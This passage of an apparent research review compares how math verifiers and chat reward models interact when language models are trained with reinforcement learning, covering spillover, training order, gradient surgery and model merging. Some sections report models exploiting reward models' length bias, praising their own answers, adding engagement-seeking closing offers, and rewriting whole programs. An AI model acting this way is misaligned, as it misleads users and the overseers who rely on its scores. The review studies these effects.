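In the table, Math-RLVR raised AlpacaEval from 4.3 to 29.9 without any chat prompts, but much of this gain probably came from the base model learning to finish its answers, since many of its responses had run on until they hit the length limit. Models that can already chat gain far less from math training. When Yin and colleagues repeated the run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, AlpacaEval rose only from 20.8 to 23.3. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) reports no gain for a Llama base model first fine-tuned on example conversations. Its AlpacaEval score was 26.8 after fine-tuning and 25.3 after further math training with a verifier. Chat training with a reward model raised the same model's MATH-500 score from 13.0 to 18.8, not far short of the 21.5 it reached with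 math training, so the asymmetry also appears in another family of models.

### The verifier inside a mixed run

The mixed run, Math-RLVR+Chat-RM, scores math prompts with a verifier and chat prompts with a reward model. Math+Chat-RM uses the same prompts but scores them all with the reward model. Comparing the two runs is meant to isolate the effect of using a verifier for the math prompts. With the verifier, the MATH-500 score was higher (81.0 against 78.6) and the AlpacaEval score was lower (46.5 against 54.0), while Arena-Hard hardly changed. Yin and colleagues conclude that a verifier slightly improves performance on competition math but lowers AlpacaEval scores somewhat.

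The gain on math may be due to chance. A second Math+Chat-RM run with a different random seed scored 80.6 on MATH-500 and 14.4 on AIME, which removes nearly all of the verifier's lead on one test and reverses it on the other. The AlpacaEval gap is less likely to be chance, because the second run scored 52.5, still 6 points above the run with the verifier. However, all of these comparisons rely on a single run with the verifier.

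The AlpacaEval comparison also changes the scale of the chat reward, not only the scorer on the math half, because the run with the verifier divided its chat scores by 20 and the other run did not. In addition, scoring math with the reward model raised AlpacaEval by 4.4 points even without chat prompts, so Math+Chat-RM may be ahead because its math half also taught some conversation, rather than because the verifier hurt chat performance.

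Yin and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the judged-only run that the spillover formula requires. To study the effect of the amount of data, they trained on 3,000 chat prompts alone, in 30 batches of 1,024 responses. The mixed run had 60 such batches, about half chat, so both models trained on roughly 30,700 chat responses. The chat-only model scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval and the mixed-run model 46.5. These scores suggest that adding math with a verifier did not harm conversation, although the comparison is rough because the mixed run had twice as many updates and a smaller chat reward.

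Yin and colleagues also applied the two rewards in sequence, with 15 passes for each stage. Math-RLVR followed by chat training produced their best MATH-500 score for a 4B model, 83.2, and an AlpacaEval score of 48.8. In the opposite order, the math stage lowered AlpacaEval from 61.2 to 52.2 and left MATH-500 at 80.4. Arena-Hard ended near 80 either way. It is unclear why a verifier would affect one chat benchmark and not the other. One reason for caution is that the chat-only baseline was unsteady, scoring 45.1 on AlpacaEval after ten passes and 61.2 after fifteen. Stopping chat training earlier would have made the same math stage look harmless or even helpful.

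The main asymmetry has stronger support. On Qwen3-8B-Base, a model twice the size, Chat-RM scored 81.0 on MATH-500 and 63.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 82.4 and 35.6 for Math-RLVR. With a second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval scores were much lower but in the same order, at 21.9 for Chat-RM and 8.9 for Math-RLVR. Neither check included a mixed run, so the finding about the verifier inside a mixed run was tested with only one model size and one judge. The researchers also note that they studied only single replies of limited length. They did not study tasks that take many steps or the long reasoning that many current models write before they answer.

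### A study in which chat training harmed math

Lanchantin and colleagues asked much the same question and got a different result on math. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already fully trained as an assistant, and trained it further with online DPO, in which the model keeps sampling new responses as it learns. For a chat prompt, the training pair was the responses that the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored highest and lowest. For a math problem, it was a correct response and an incorrect one. AMC23 is another math competition. GPT-4o judged the chat benchmarks.

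| Training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Math only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then math | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Math, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Mixed run | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat training alone lowered the MATH-500 score by 12.4 points. Chat training after math training lowered it by 25.4 points and left the model worse at math than at the start. The standard errors are about 1.6 points, so sampling noise in the answers can't explain either loss, although there was only one training run of each kind. The mixed run kept nearly all of the math gain, so including verifiable rewards in the same batches evidently protected math performance from the effects of chat training.

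Part of that protection may come from how the researchers chose which version of each model to keep. For the chat-only run, they kept the version with the highest reward model score, adjusted for length. For the mixed run, they kept the version with the best average of the chat and math scores, so they probably would not have kept a version that had lost its math ability.

The chat columns are harder to interpret because the chat-only run had 1,000 chat prompts, the mixed run 50,000, and the chat stage after math 100,000. The mixed run scored higher than the chat-only run on AlpacaEval (65.6 to 62.8), but the difference could come from more varied chat prompts instead of the math reward.

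The run that trained on chat and then on math avoids this problem, because its second stage added no chat prompts. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 62.8 to 71.9 during that stage. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard contain some math and coding questions, so getting better at math raises the scores. By the same reasoning, the AlpacaEval score should also have risen in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, but it fell by 9 points. The two studies therefore disagree in both directions.

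### Does judged training help or harm math?

The results differ more on math, with a gain of 7.6 points in one case and a loss of 12.4 in the other. The chat-only runs that produced these results differed in almost every respect.

| | Yin and colleagues | Lanchantin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Chat prompts | 5,000, from UltraFeedback | 1,000, from WildChat |
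| Reward model | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Athene-RM-8B |
| Algorithm | PPO | online DPO |
| Parameter updates | 240 | up to 1,500 |
| Version tested | last | best by reward-model score |

The small number of prompts is the easiest difference to rule out, because Lanchantin and colleagues used 100,000 chat prompts in the run that trained on math and then on chat, and math performance fell even further. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, doesn't seem to be the cause either, since Bhaskar and colleagues drew their chat prompts from it and math performance improved.

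A base model has a lot of room for easy improvement, while an instruction-tuned model has less room to improve and more existing ability that training could damage. Chat-RM had already reached 77.2 on MATH-500 after one pass through its prompts, or four batches, which suggests that training was mostly bringing out abilities the model already had. But the starting model can't be the whole explanation, because Yin and colleagues also ran their chat training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and MATH-500 rose from 43.6 to 47.2. That is only 18 more problems out of 500, so it is weak evidence of a gain, but it is much better evidence that chat training doesn't always damage an instruction-tuned model.

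Bhaskar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that got worse at math in the study by Lanchantin and colleagues. It initially scored 45.2 on MATH-500. Fine-tuning on responses written by Google's Gemini lowered the score to 28.8, and chat training with GRPO and an earlier Skywork reward model then raised it to 50.6. So chat training with a reward model can improve this model's math, but the result is harder to interpret because the later gain may have been partly a recovery of what the fine-tuning had suppressed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 74.6 to 54.0 in the same fine-tuning and recovered only to 65.8.

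There is also reason to doubt that the judge's preferences caused the gain on Qwen3. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Qwen3-8B improved substantially on math benchmarks even when training rewarded incorrect answers, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 did not. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a Qwen2.5 math model but eventually lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two chat studies showed the same split, but these experiments involved no judge. Mao and colleagues gave two versions of OLMo-2 identical responses with identical random rewards and got different outcomes, so the model being trained must account for some of the difference. The task matters too, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of task.

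The leaked test problems described in *Reasoning or Memorization?* may also have contributed. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, the rate was 0% for both. But leakage can't explain all of Yin and colleagues' results, because Chat-RM also beat the base model on the 2026 AIME, which took place after Alibaba released Qwen3, at least when each model had only a few attempts per problem. Their study doesn't include a run with random rewards on the chat prompts, which would show how much of the math gain depends on the judge.

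Reward models differ in how well they recognize correct math. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) tested several on grade-school problems. The best scored a wrong solution above a correct one about 3% of the time, and the worst did so more than 12% of the time. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's family of reasoning models, describes a related problem in training. Leaving math prompts in the chat stage, where a reward model scored the answers, lowered the score on the 2025 AIME by 2%, so the developers removed those prompts. Without them, the same stage raised scores on the 2024 AIME by 1.5 to 2.6 points and on a coding benchmark by 9 to 11 points.

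This may explain the clash. If Athene-RM-8B scores reasoning poorly, training on any math questions among the WildChat prompts would have reinforced bad reasoning, whereas models learned math well even when Skywork-Reward-V2 alone scored the math problems. Nobody has tested this directly by training the same model with both. A better reward model does not necessarily do less damage, however. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced their reward model with a stronger one, chat scores rose but scores on a test of general knowledge fell from 61.7 to 47.7. With a weaker reward model, they fell only to 54.6.

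Bhaskar and colleagues trained their fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three algorithms. Its MATH-500 score rose from 28.8 to 36.2 with DPO, 40.6 with PPO and 50.6 with GRPO. DPO's smaller gain fits the conflicting results, but it is still a gain. Their DPO runs sampled all responses before training began, so they don't show what online DPO would do. Lanchantin and colleagues also trained on chat with GRPO, but their cross-task comparison covers only online DPO.

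The run by Lanchantin and colleagues could have had six times as many updates as the run by Yin and colleagues, and longer optimization against a reward model gives a policy more time to exploit the model's flaws. But in the shorter run, Chat-RM's MATH-500 score rose from 77.2 after one pass to 79.2 after fifteen. The chat stage in *Nemotron-Cascade* lasted about 800 updates, with larger batches, and still improved math. Long training is therefore not harmful in itself, though it could make a poor reward model more harmful.

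The evidence suggests that judged training on chat usually leaves math performance intact or improves it, and that the loss Lanchantin and colleagues found is an exception. The most plausible cause is the reward model, probably in combination with the starting model and the large number of updates. To test the reward model's role, one could rerun online DPO from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2 in place of Athene-RM-8B and change nothing else.

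### From scores to habits

Some of the 12.4 points that Lanchantin and colleagues' model lost on MATH-500 could reflect a spillover of style rather than a loss of skill. Their math prompts asked for a final answer in a box, and their chat prompts did not. A model that has learned to answer everything as if in conversation might solve a problem but present the answer in a form that the checker rejects. Yin and colleagues ruled this out for their own runs by sorting the errors, but Lanchantin and colleagues report only the scores, which don't separate the two causes.

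A changed habit seems a more likely explanation than a lost ability for the falls on IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether a response obeys rules such as "do not use commas." The chat stage in *Nemotron-Cascade* lowered IFEval scores by 12 to 21 points while reasoning scores rose. The developers attribute this partly to a reward model that favors qualities people like over strict obedience, and partly to an overlap between their training prompts and the test prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues saw the score of their fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fall from 70.8 to 61.2 with GRPO. They also attribute the fall to the reward model, which can't easily detect whether a response has followed such a rule. The trained models could probably still leave out commas but became less likely to do so. IFEval can't confirm this, because a response that breaks the rule gets a zero in either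 case. Both results are also before-and-after comparisons, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward.

Bhaskar and colleagues counted how often their chat-trained models praised their own answers ("Here is a comprehensive response") or ended by offering more help to keep the user engaged. In the models that reason before answering, self-praise rose by 22 percentage points during the reinforcement learning stage, and closing offers rose by 23. These counts come from chat prompts, so they are evidence that a judged reward can reinforce such habits on judged tasks, but they don't show whether the habits also appear in math solutions.

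The models that Yin and colleagues trained would be well suited to that question. Math-RLVR and Math-RM were trained on the same problems in the same order, so if one flatters users more or sounds more certain in conversation, the prompts can't be the reason. The two mixed runs would allow a similar comparison if both used the same scale for the chat reward and each were repeated with several seeds. Their Arena-Hard scores are nearly equal, at 76.3 and 76.6, but their behavior could still differ greatly, because a judge may score a confident answer and a careful one equally well.

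## Experiments that compare mixed, sequential and separate training

A developer who wants a model to be good at both math and conversation can apply the two rewards in the same batches, apply them one after the other, or train separate copies and combine them afterwards. If the harm comes from the two rewards competing within each update, sequential and separate training should avoid it. Most experiments comparing these methods report benchmark scores, which are evidence about interference. Two also measured policy entropy (how spread out the model's choices of next word are). Entropy is closer than any benchmark score to a disposition that carries over from one kind of reward to the other.

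### Training on one domain after the other

Cai and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a correctness check for about 8,500 math problems and a reward model for 7,500 chat prompts. They went through the prompts twice in each stage. The math average below covers MATH-500, the AIME and a grade-school test. The chat average covers AlpacaEval, a creative-writing test and WildBench, whose scores run from −100 to 100.

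| Training of Qwen-2.5-7B | Math average | Chat average |
|---|---|---|
| Math only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Math, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then math | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Mixed run | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Mixed run with modular gradient surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 |

In sequential training, the second stage lowered scores on the skill trained first. A math stage lowered the chat-trained model's chat score by 6.9 points, while a chat stage lowered the math-trained model's math score by only 1.3 points. On Llama, the chat average was 29.2 after chat training alone and fell to −0.1 after a math stage.

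Cai and colleagues also report what they call rigidity, where training on one domain limits how much the model can learn from the next. When chat training followed math training, the model finished 9.6 points below the chat-only model. The gap was still 8.6 points when the math stage was twice as long, so it is probably not due to chance. The evidence that chat training limits later math learning is much weaker. When math training followed chat training, the model finished only 0.9 points below the math-only model, and that shortfall came entirely from the AIME, where it amounts to five correct answers out of 120 attempts. With a longer chat stage first, the model slightly outscored the math-only one.

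Some of the forgetting may be a change in how the model formats its answers. In preliminary runs that rewarded only correct answers, math scores fell sharply during the chat stage. They held up when the math reward also required the reasoning and the response to appear in fixed tags. However, the runs without the tag requirement also used a bonus for high entropy, so the tags may not fully explain the difference. A Qwen model trained on math, then chat, then instruction following ended with a math average of 0.9, yet did about as well as the other models on tests of general knowledge and logic. It had probably stopped giving answers in a form that the checker accepts.

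### Entropy carries over

Cai and colleagues tracked the average entropy on each stage's training prompts. Entropy usually fell during math training and rose during chat training, and these changes persisted into the next stage. A model trained on math first had lower entropy on chat prompts than the chat-only model did, while one trained on chat first entered its math stage with higher entropy.

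This is close to a measurement of spillover in sequential training. But there was no control with random rewards, so the effect could come from the math prompts rather than the reward for correctness. The math stage also lacked the chat stage's penalty for drifting from the reference model, so math training could more easily narrow the model's range of outputs.

In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a wider set of tasks. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math, code, question answering and creative writing. The first three had verifiable rewards. For writing, GPT-4.1-mini compared each response with a reference text and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Training on math or code lowered entropy on all four tasks, and training on writing raised it on all four. The size of the change depended mainly on the training task and little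 on how similar that task was to the one being measured.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model learns to behave as if it were sampled at a different temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Rescaling the network's last layer would be enough to do this on every prompt. In the toy model of elaboration, this would change the shared parameter *s*. Li and colleagues did not measure the rescaling directly, and their entropy figures compare each model only with its own starting point.

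They varied the sampling temperature during training to see whether entropy affects performance. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 cut the QA model's accuracy from 51.4% to 13.9%. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.1 raised the writing model's win rate from 78.3% to 82.5%. These runs only roughly imitate the effect of earlier training, because the temperature also determines which responses training can reinforce. Neither study examined effects a reader would notice, such as whether a model with math training writes more predictable stories.

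### Mixed batches and conflicting gradients

In their mixed run, Cai and colleagues drew equal numbers of math and chat prompts and used the same total number of updates as in the sequential runs. The resulting model did worse on math than the math-only model and worse on chat than the chat-only model. They also tried mixtures with 10% and 90% math. Math scores rose steadily with the share of math prompts, but even at 90% they stayed below those of the math-only model. Chat scores followed no simple pattern as the share changed.

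Nearly all of the equal mixture's loss on chat came from one benchmark. The mixture scored 26.2 on AlpacaEval, against 57.2 for the chat-only model, but it was slightly ahead on WildBench and only a point behind on creative writing. A general loss of conversational ability would have lowered all three scores. The loss also disappeared when the researchers added instruction-following prompts to the mixture, which raised the chat average from 38.0 to 49.3. The original result may therefore be partly due to a change of style that AlpacaEval's judge scored lower, or to chance.

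Cai and colleagues attribute the loss to gradient conflict. During mixed training of both models, they computed the math and chat gradients separately and measured the cosine between them. When the cosine is negative, an update for one domain makes the other worse, to first order. The cosine was often negative, and the conflict varied from one part of the network to another.

Gradient surgery, an older method from multi-task learning, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding the two together. If the inner product of the math gradient m and the chat gradient c is negative, it replaces m with

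**m′ = m − (⟨m, c⟩ ÷ ‖c‖²) × c**

and changes c in the same way, using the original m. Take a model with two parameters, where m = (4, 0) and c = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −4. The plain sum is (3, 1), and its inner product with c is −2, so this update would make chat worse. Surgery gives

- m′ = (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2)
- c′ = (−1, 1) + ¼ × (4, 0) = (0, 1)

and their sum is (2, 3). Its inner product with c is 1, so chat now improves. Its inner product with m is 8, where the plain sum had 12, so math improves more slowly.

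Cai and colleagues apply this test to each module of the network separately. The inner product for the whole model is the sum of the modules' inner products, so its sign can differ from that of an individual module. If one module contributes −4 and another +3, surgery on the whole model changes both, although only the first has a conflict. If they contribute −4 and +5, surgery on the whole model changes neither, and the conflict in the first remains. Modular surgery changes only the first module in both cases.

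Averaged over all benchmarks, modular surgery raised the mixed run's score from 40.4 to 44.9 on Qwen and from 25.9 to 30.2 on Llama. Surgery on the whole model reached 44.2 and 30.1, so working module by module added little. Qwen's largest gain was on AlpacaEval, the benchmark that had lowered the plain mixture's average. When the mix included instruction following, modular surgery raised Qwen's average by only 0.4 points, but Llama's by 5.3.

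Gradient surgery would not stop every kind of spillover. In the toy model's most worrying case, a habit does not affect the judge's score, so the chat gradient neither encourages nor discourages it and there is no conflict for surgery to remove.

It is also unclear whether gradient conflict causes the losses. *One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 runs of a controlled test. The two domains' gradients were aligned in nine runs, but some of those still showed large losses after the next update. Two measures of gradient alignment correlated only weakly with the later losses (−0.19 and −0.22). How far one update reversed the previous one's changes to token probabilities predicted the losses better, with a correlation of 0.40, although the uncertainty interval ran from 0.05 to 0.69. A training method that discourages such reversals scored 5.7% higher than modular surgery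 on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Which tasks do the damage

Li and colleagues measure the effect of training on task *i* on a model's performance at task *j* by what they call backward transfer:

**transfer from i to j = log(accuracy on j after training on i) − log(accuracy on j before)**

Training on QA cut the writing win rate from 74.2% to 63.0%, a transfer of −0.16. Training on math or code changed it by less than 3 points. All three tasks had verifiable rewards, so the kind of reward can't explain why QA training hurt writing so much more. In the QA task, the model had to pick the correct answer from 16 candidates and write it out. This may have encouraged terse responses, but the study reports only scores.

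Li and colleagues predict the result of a training sequence by assuming that each task has the same proportional effect wherever it comes in the order. The writing specialist won 78.3% of comparisons, so a QA stage afterwards should lower its win rate to 78.3 × 63.0 ÷ 74.2 = 66.5%. They used such predictions to choose the order code, math, QA, writing. Training in this order beat a mixed run on every domain, with averages of 60.4 against 54.8 on math and 84.2 against 83.0 on writing. More than half of the lead on math came from AMC23, a small test.

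Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, tried this order on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which Alibaba had already trained to reason at length. A language model again judged the writing.

| Score | Start | After code | After math | After QA | After writing | Mixed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 43.2 | 59.6 | 66.5 | 59.9 | 57.7 | 64.8 |
| Code | 29.6 | 52.7 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 48.6 |
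| QA | 60.6 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.1 |
| Writing | 82.4 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 86.5 | 87.0 |

In the sequential run, the math score fell 8.8 points after the math stage, and three quarters of that loss came during the QA stage, which has a verifiable reward. When Ding and colleagues trained a math specialist on writing, which has a judged reward, with no QA in between, its math score rose slightly, from 66.8 to 67.2, so judged training did not by itself harm math. The mixed run averaged 65.6 overall, against 64.3 for the sequential run, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of that size could be chance.

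Interference can also be small. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) covers math, code, science, instruction following and tool use, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base after supervised training on 14 million examples. Its mixed model beat the math specialist on the 2025 AIME, 73.4 to 70.4, and came within about 2 points of the code specialist on two coding tests. All five rewards were verifiable, so the study is evidence about mixing tasks but not about mixing verifiable rewards with judged ones. The instruction-following prompts came from WildChat, which Cai and colleagues used for chat, but here a program checked whether each response followed explicit rules.

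The two models differed more on individual problems than on average. Both attempted each of the 30 AIME problems 64 times. According to the table of results, the mixed model did better on 12 problems, worse on nine and the same on nine, but the text gives 16, 11 and 3. Four problems account for most of the gain, including one where the success rate rose from 5% to 55%. The success rate fell by more than 20 percentage points on two others.

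### Where in the network the damage occurs

Ding and colleagues investigated why QA training hurt math performance. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients stayed near zero throughout their mixed run, so the first-order formula would predict almost no effect. When measured module by module, however, the gradients consistently conflicted in some modules and aligned in others.

They then compared the specialists neuron by neuron, where a neuron is one unit in the network's MLP layers. For each task, they listed the 10% of neurons in each layer that training had changed most. The overlap between any two tasks' lists (the number of neurons on both, divided by the number on either) was below 0.19. Two random lists of this length would overlap by about 0.05, so the tasks shared more neurons than expected by chance, but most of the listed neurons differed between tasks.

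Tasks share many more of the neurons they use. The lists of most active neurons overlapped by 0.515 for math and QA, but only by 0.26 to 0.30 for writing and each of the other tasks. Training on QA can therefore affect math by changing neurons that math also uses. Where training on math and training on QA had both strongly changed the same neurons, the changes went in opposite directions in some early layers and in the same direction in some middle layers. For code and math, which help each other, the changes mostly went in the same direction. The low overlap for writing, the judged task in this set, suggests that it should interfere least, which fits the finding that a writing stage after math did no harm.

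To test this account, the researchers undid the QA stage's changes in selected neurons. They chose neurons that both tasks used heavily, that QA training had changed a lot, and where its changes opposed those from math. Resetting 1.3% of neurons restored a fifth of the lost math performance, while resetting the same number at random restored none. Resetting a wider selection, 9.8% of units including parts of the attention layers, restored 57% and lowered the QA score by only 0.13 points. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation about where in the model the math loss arises, because the intervention itself changed the score.

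The near-zero gradient cosine is less puzzling once math training has converged, because the math gradient is then small and so is the first-order effect of any later change. The effect then depends on curvature, meaning how quickly performance falls as the parameters move. At the end of the math stage, the curvature along the changes selected for reversal was 4.5 to 7.4 times as high as along random ones. It was negative at two of the three later points the researchers measured, so this explanation fits the beginning of QA training better than the end.

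A short return to math training reversed most of the loss in math. After the full sequence, 135 more updates on math alone raised the math score from 57.7 to 66.0 and changed every other score by less than a point. The original math stage had produced a similar gain, from 59.6 to 66.5, in 180 updates. Because the recovery was not much faster than the original learning, it is weak evidence that the model had retained the skill.

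### The dispute over order

Li and colleagues recommend training on tasks with checkable answers first and on writing last, while Cai and colleagues recommend starting with chat. Both base their advice partly on the same observation, that training on math lowers entropy and training on open-ended tasks raises it. Cai and colleagues argue that higher entropy helps a model explore different solutions when it moves on to math. Li and colleagues argue that higher entropy makes the model less accurate on QA, and that the lower entropy left by math and code benefits writing.

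The case for training on chat first is weak even in the study that makes it. Averaged over all benchmarks, chat first scored higher on Qwen (42.0 to 39.7), but math first scored higher on Llama (27.9 to 21.5). In Llama's chat-first run, the math stage wiped out the gains on chat, and the entropy argument doesn't explain why Llama differed from Qwen. When Cai and colleagues doubled the length of both stages on Qwen, the chat-first model got slightly worse in both domains.

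The case for training on writing last depends heavily on QA. Li and colleagues predict that QA accuracy ends at about 51% if math comes before QA and about 39% if math comes after it. They predict that writing ends at 73% or more if QA comes before it and below 67% if QA comes after. These two effects largely determine the sequence of math, QA and writing, as the direct effect of math on writing is small. An order with writing second and QA last ranked first on their validation data, but they rejected it because of their argument about entropy.

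Ding and colleagues found that training on QA after math seriously damaged math, while training on math after QA left QA almost unchanged, at 63.0 compared with 63.3 for the specialist. *When Domains Interact* (2026), a study of sequences of reasoning tasks, reports better results when math comes before science. Its worst order was science, then math, then logic, which averaged about 56%. In sequential runs, Lanchantin and colleagues got better results with chat before math, while Yin and colleagues found a tradeoff.

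The best order therefore seems to depend on the model and the tasks, and knowing which task has the judged reward is not enough to predict it. Both arguments about entropy could still be right for different models. Cai and colleagues started from base models, Li and colleagues started from a model that could already follow instructions, and either too little or too much entropy may do harm. Nobody has tested this by training both kinds of model on the same tasks in both orders.

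### Combining separate specialists

Some developers of large models prefer to train separate specialists. The simplest way to combine them is to average their parameters. When Cai and colleagues did this on Qwen, the merged model scored 59.6 on math, close to the math specialist, but only 6.9 on chat, compared with 47.9 for the chat specialist.

Li and colleagues used TIES-Merging, which discards small parameter changes and resolves conflicts in the direction of the others before combining them. Their merged model came within about 2 points of the specialists on math, code and QA. On writing, the only task with a judged reward, it scored 67.5, below both the writing specialist's 78.3 and the starting model's 74.2. The QA specialist had also become worse at writing, so merging its parameters probably made the merged model worse at writing too.

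Neither merged model had been through a mixed update, so conflict within a batch can't have caused these losses. Changes that work well in separate networks can evidently interfere when combined in one. Averaging two models also halves the changes each one learned, which may be why Cai and colleagues found such a large drop in chat performance. Math was less exposed because even the chat specialist scored 54.8 on it.

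*To Mix or To Merge* also uses distillation, which combines specialists without averaging them. A student model writes the responses, and the specialist for each domain supplies the probabilities that the student learns to match. The distilled model averaged 61.6 over nine benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for the mixed run, 61.0 for TIES-Merging and 53.7 for plain averaging. It matched or beat the specialists on several of their own tests, so a network of this size can learn all five skills. If a mixed run falls short on similar tasks, the course of training is a more likely cause than a lack of capacity. The mixed run took 58.3% of the computing time needed for the specialists and the distillation together.

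The methods differed much more in how well the models judged their own reasoning. The researchers showed each model the reasoning it had written for a problem, without the final answer, and asked whether that reasoning was enough to support a correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 83.3 on this test. The average was 82.3 after TIES-Merging and 81.0 after distillation, but it fell to 58.1 after the mixed run. The five specialists scored between 77.0 and 91.1, so no single reward accounts for the drop.

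This looks like a side effect of mixing, but the mixed run lasted 1,000 updates, compared with 400 for each specialist, and longer training could have had the same effect. The test also counted any response without a readable verdict as a judgment that the reasoning was insufficient. The mixed model may therefore have become worse at assessing its reasoning, or only less likely to state its verdict in the required form.

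## Tests of answer length and persistence

Length is the easiest habit to count, but a total can combine two habits: persistence in reasoning and elaboration in the answer. Many current models write their reasoning between special markers, then write the answer that the user sees. A model that reasons for 900 tokens about the wedding question and replies in 50 has the same total as one that reasons for 50 and replies in 900. Most of the results below are counts or descriptions of what models wrote, so they are evidence about habits, but few come from runs with the controls needed to measure spillover.

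### Visible length under different rewards

Yin and colleagues trained their models without hidden reasoning, so their token counts cover everything the models wrote. The table gives the median number of tokens per response on the two chat benchmarks.

| Run | Prompts | Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 668 | 613 |
| Math-RM | math | reward model | 400 | 698 |
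| Math-RLVR | math | verifier | 434–440 | 734 |
| Web-RLVR | web questions | verifier | 434–440 | 740 |
| Math+Chat-RM | math and chat | reward model | 665 | 892 |
| Chat-RM | chat | reward model | 729 | 970 |

Math-RM and Math-RLVR differ only in the scorer, so comparing them best isolates its effect. Chat answers were about 35 tokens shorter after training with the reward model than with the verifier, a gap small enough to be chance. Scoring math with a reward model therefore did not make chat answers longer. Training with the reward model on web questions did, with a median of 528 tokens on AlpacaEval. The reward model seems to increase length mainly on prompts where a longer answer can include more information.

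Yin and colleagues found that the median solution on MATH-500 stayed between 433 and 557 tokens in every run, including Chat-RM, which produced the longest chat answers. The median before training was 466 tokens, so any spillover in length from chat training to math added at most 91 tokens to the median solution.

The starting model is a poor baseline for chat because a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers reached the 4,096-token limit. Math-RLVR lowered the mean length on that benchmark from 1,444 tokens to 861 but raised the median from 613 to 734. Whether math training made chat answers longer therefore depends on which average is used.

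In a mixed run, with a verifier on web questions and the reward model on chat, Arena-Hard answers had a median length of 802 tokens, 168 fewer than Chat-RM's. The verifiable half may have shortened the chat answers, but the mixed run also had half as many chat prompts and a smaller chat reward, and either could have shortened them.

Length explains little of the difference in chat scores. When Arena-Hard's scoring adjusts for length and formatting, Chat-RM falls from 79.4 to 77.0, still far above Math-RLVR at 62.8.

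Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses in their math runs sometimes became drastically shorter, and that the reward on held-out problems fell too. This was more likely when they trained faster and kept the reference model fixed. They suspect this happened because the responses had split into one very short cluster and one very long one. On chat prompts, responses grew longer because the model exploited the reward model's bias toward length. Neither change is spillover, because each occurred on the task being rewarded. Policy entropy can also fall while average length stays stable, as it did in some of their math runs.

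### Rewriting a program to fix one bug

In code, elaboration can mean unnecessary changes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to fix bugs in 22,000 Python programs, with unit tests as the reward. They measured the size of each fix by the number of tokens it inserted or deleted. The prompt told the model not to rewrite everything from scratch, but it learned to do so. A rewrite and a small patch earn the same reward if both pass the tests, although a programmer would usually prefer to review the patch.

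The researchers then added a judged reward on the same prompts. A second model, called a discriminator, learns to distinguish human fixes from generated ones, and its output multiplies the test result:

**reward = (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) × estimated probability that a human wrote the fix**

In a hypothetical example, a passing rewrite might earn 0.1 and a small passing patch 0.6, while a failing patch earns 0 however human it looks. With this reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the level reached with the tests alone, and the sizes of the fixes closely matched those of human programmers' fixes. The judged reward applied directly to coding prompts, so this is a way to control a habit that the verifier doesn't score, not an example of a habit spreading from one task to another.

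Damani and colleagues also trained a model to write stories. They call the main reward verifiable, but it is a judged reward in this report's terms because a language model decided whether each generated story was better than a human one. After training on that reward alone, about 30% of the stories were overwritten or overly descriptive, compared with almost none under the other methods. Adding the discriminator prevented this and lowered the win rate only slightly.

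When the discriminator received full stories, it also relied heavily on length to tell human from machine writing, and the length of the generated stories fluctuated widely during training. Training was steadier when the discriminator received short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead. A learned scorer can evidently pick up length as a shortcut even if its training data contain no preference for long answers.

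### Hidden reasoning on chat prompts

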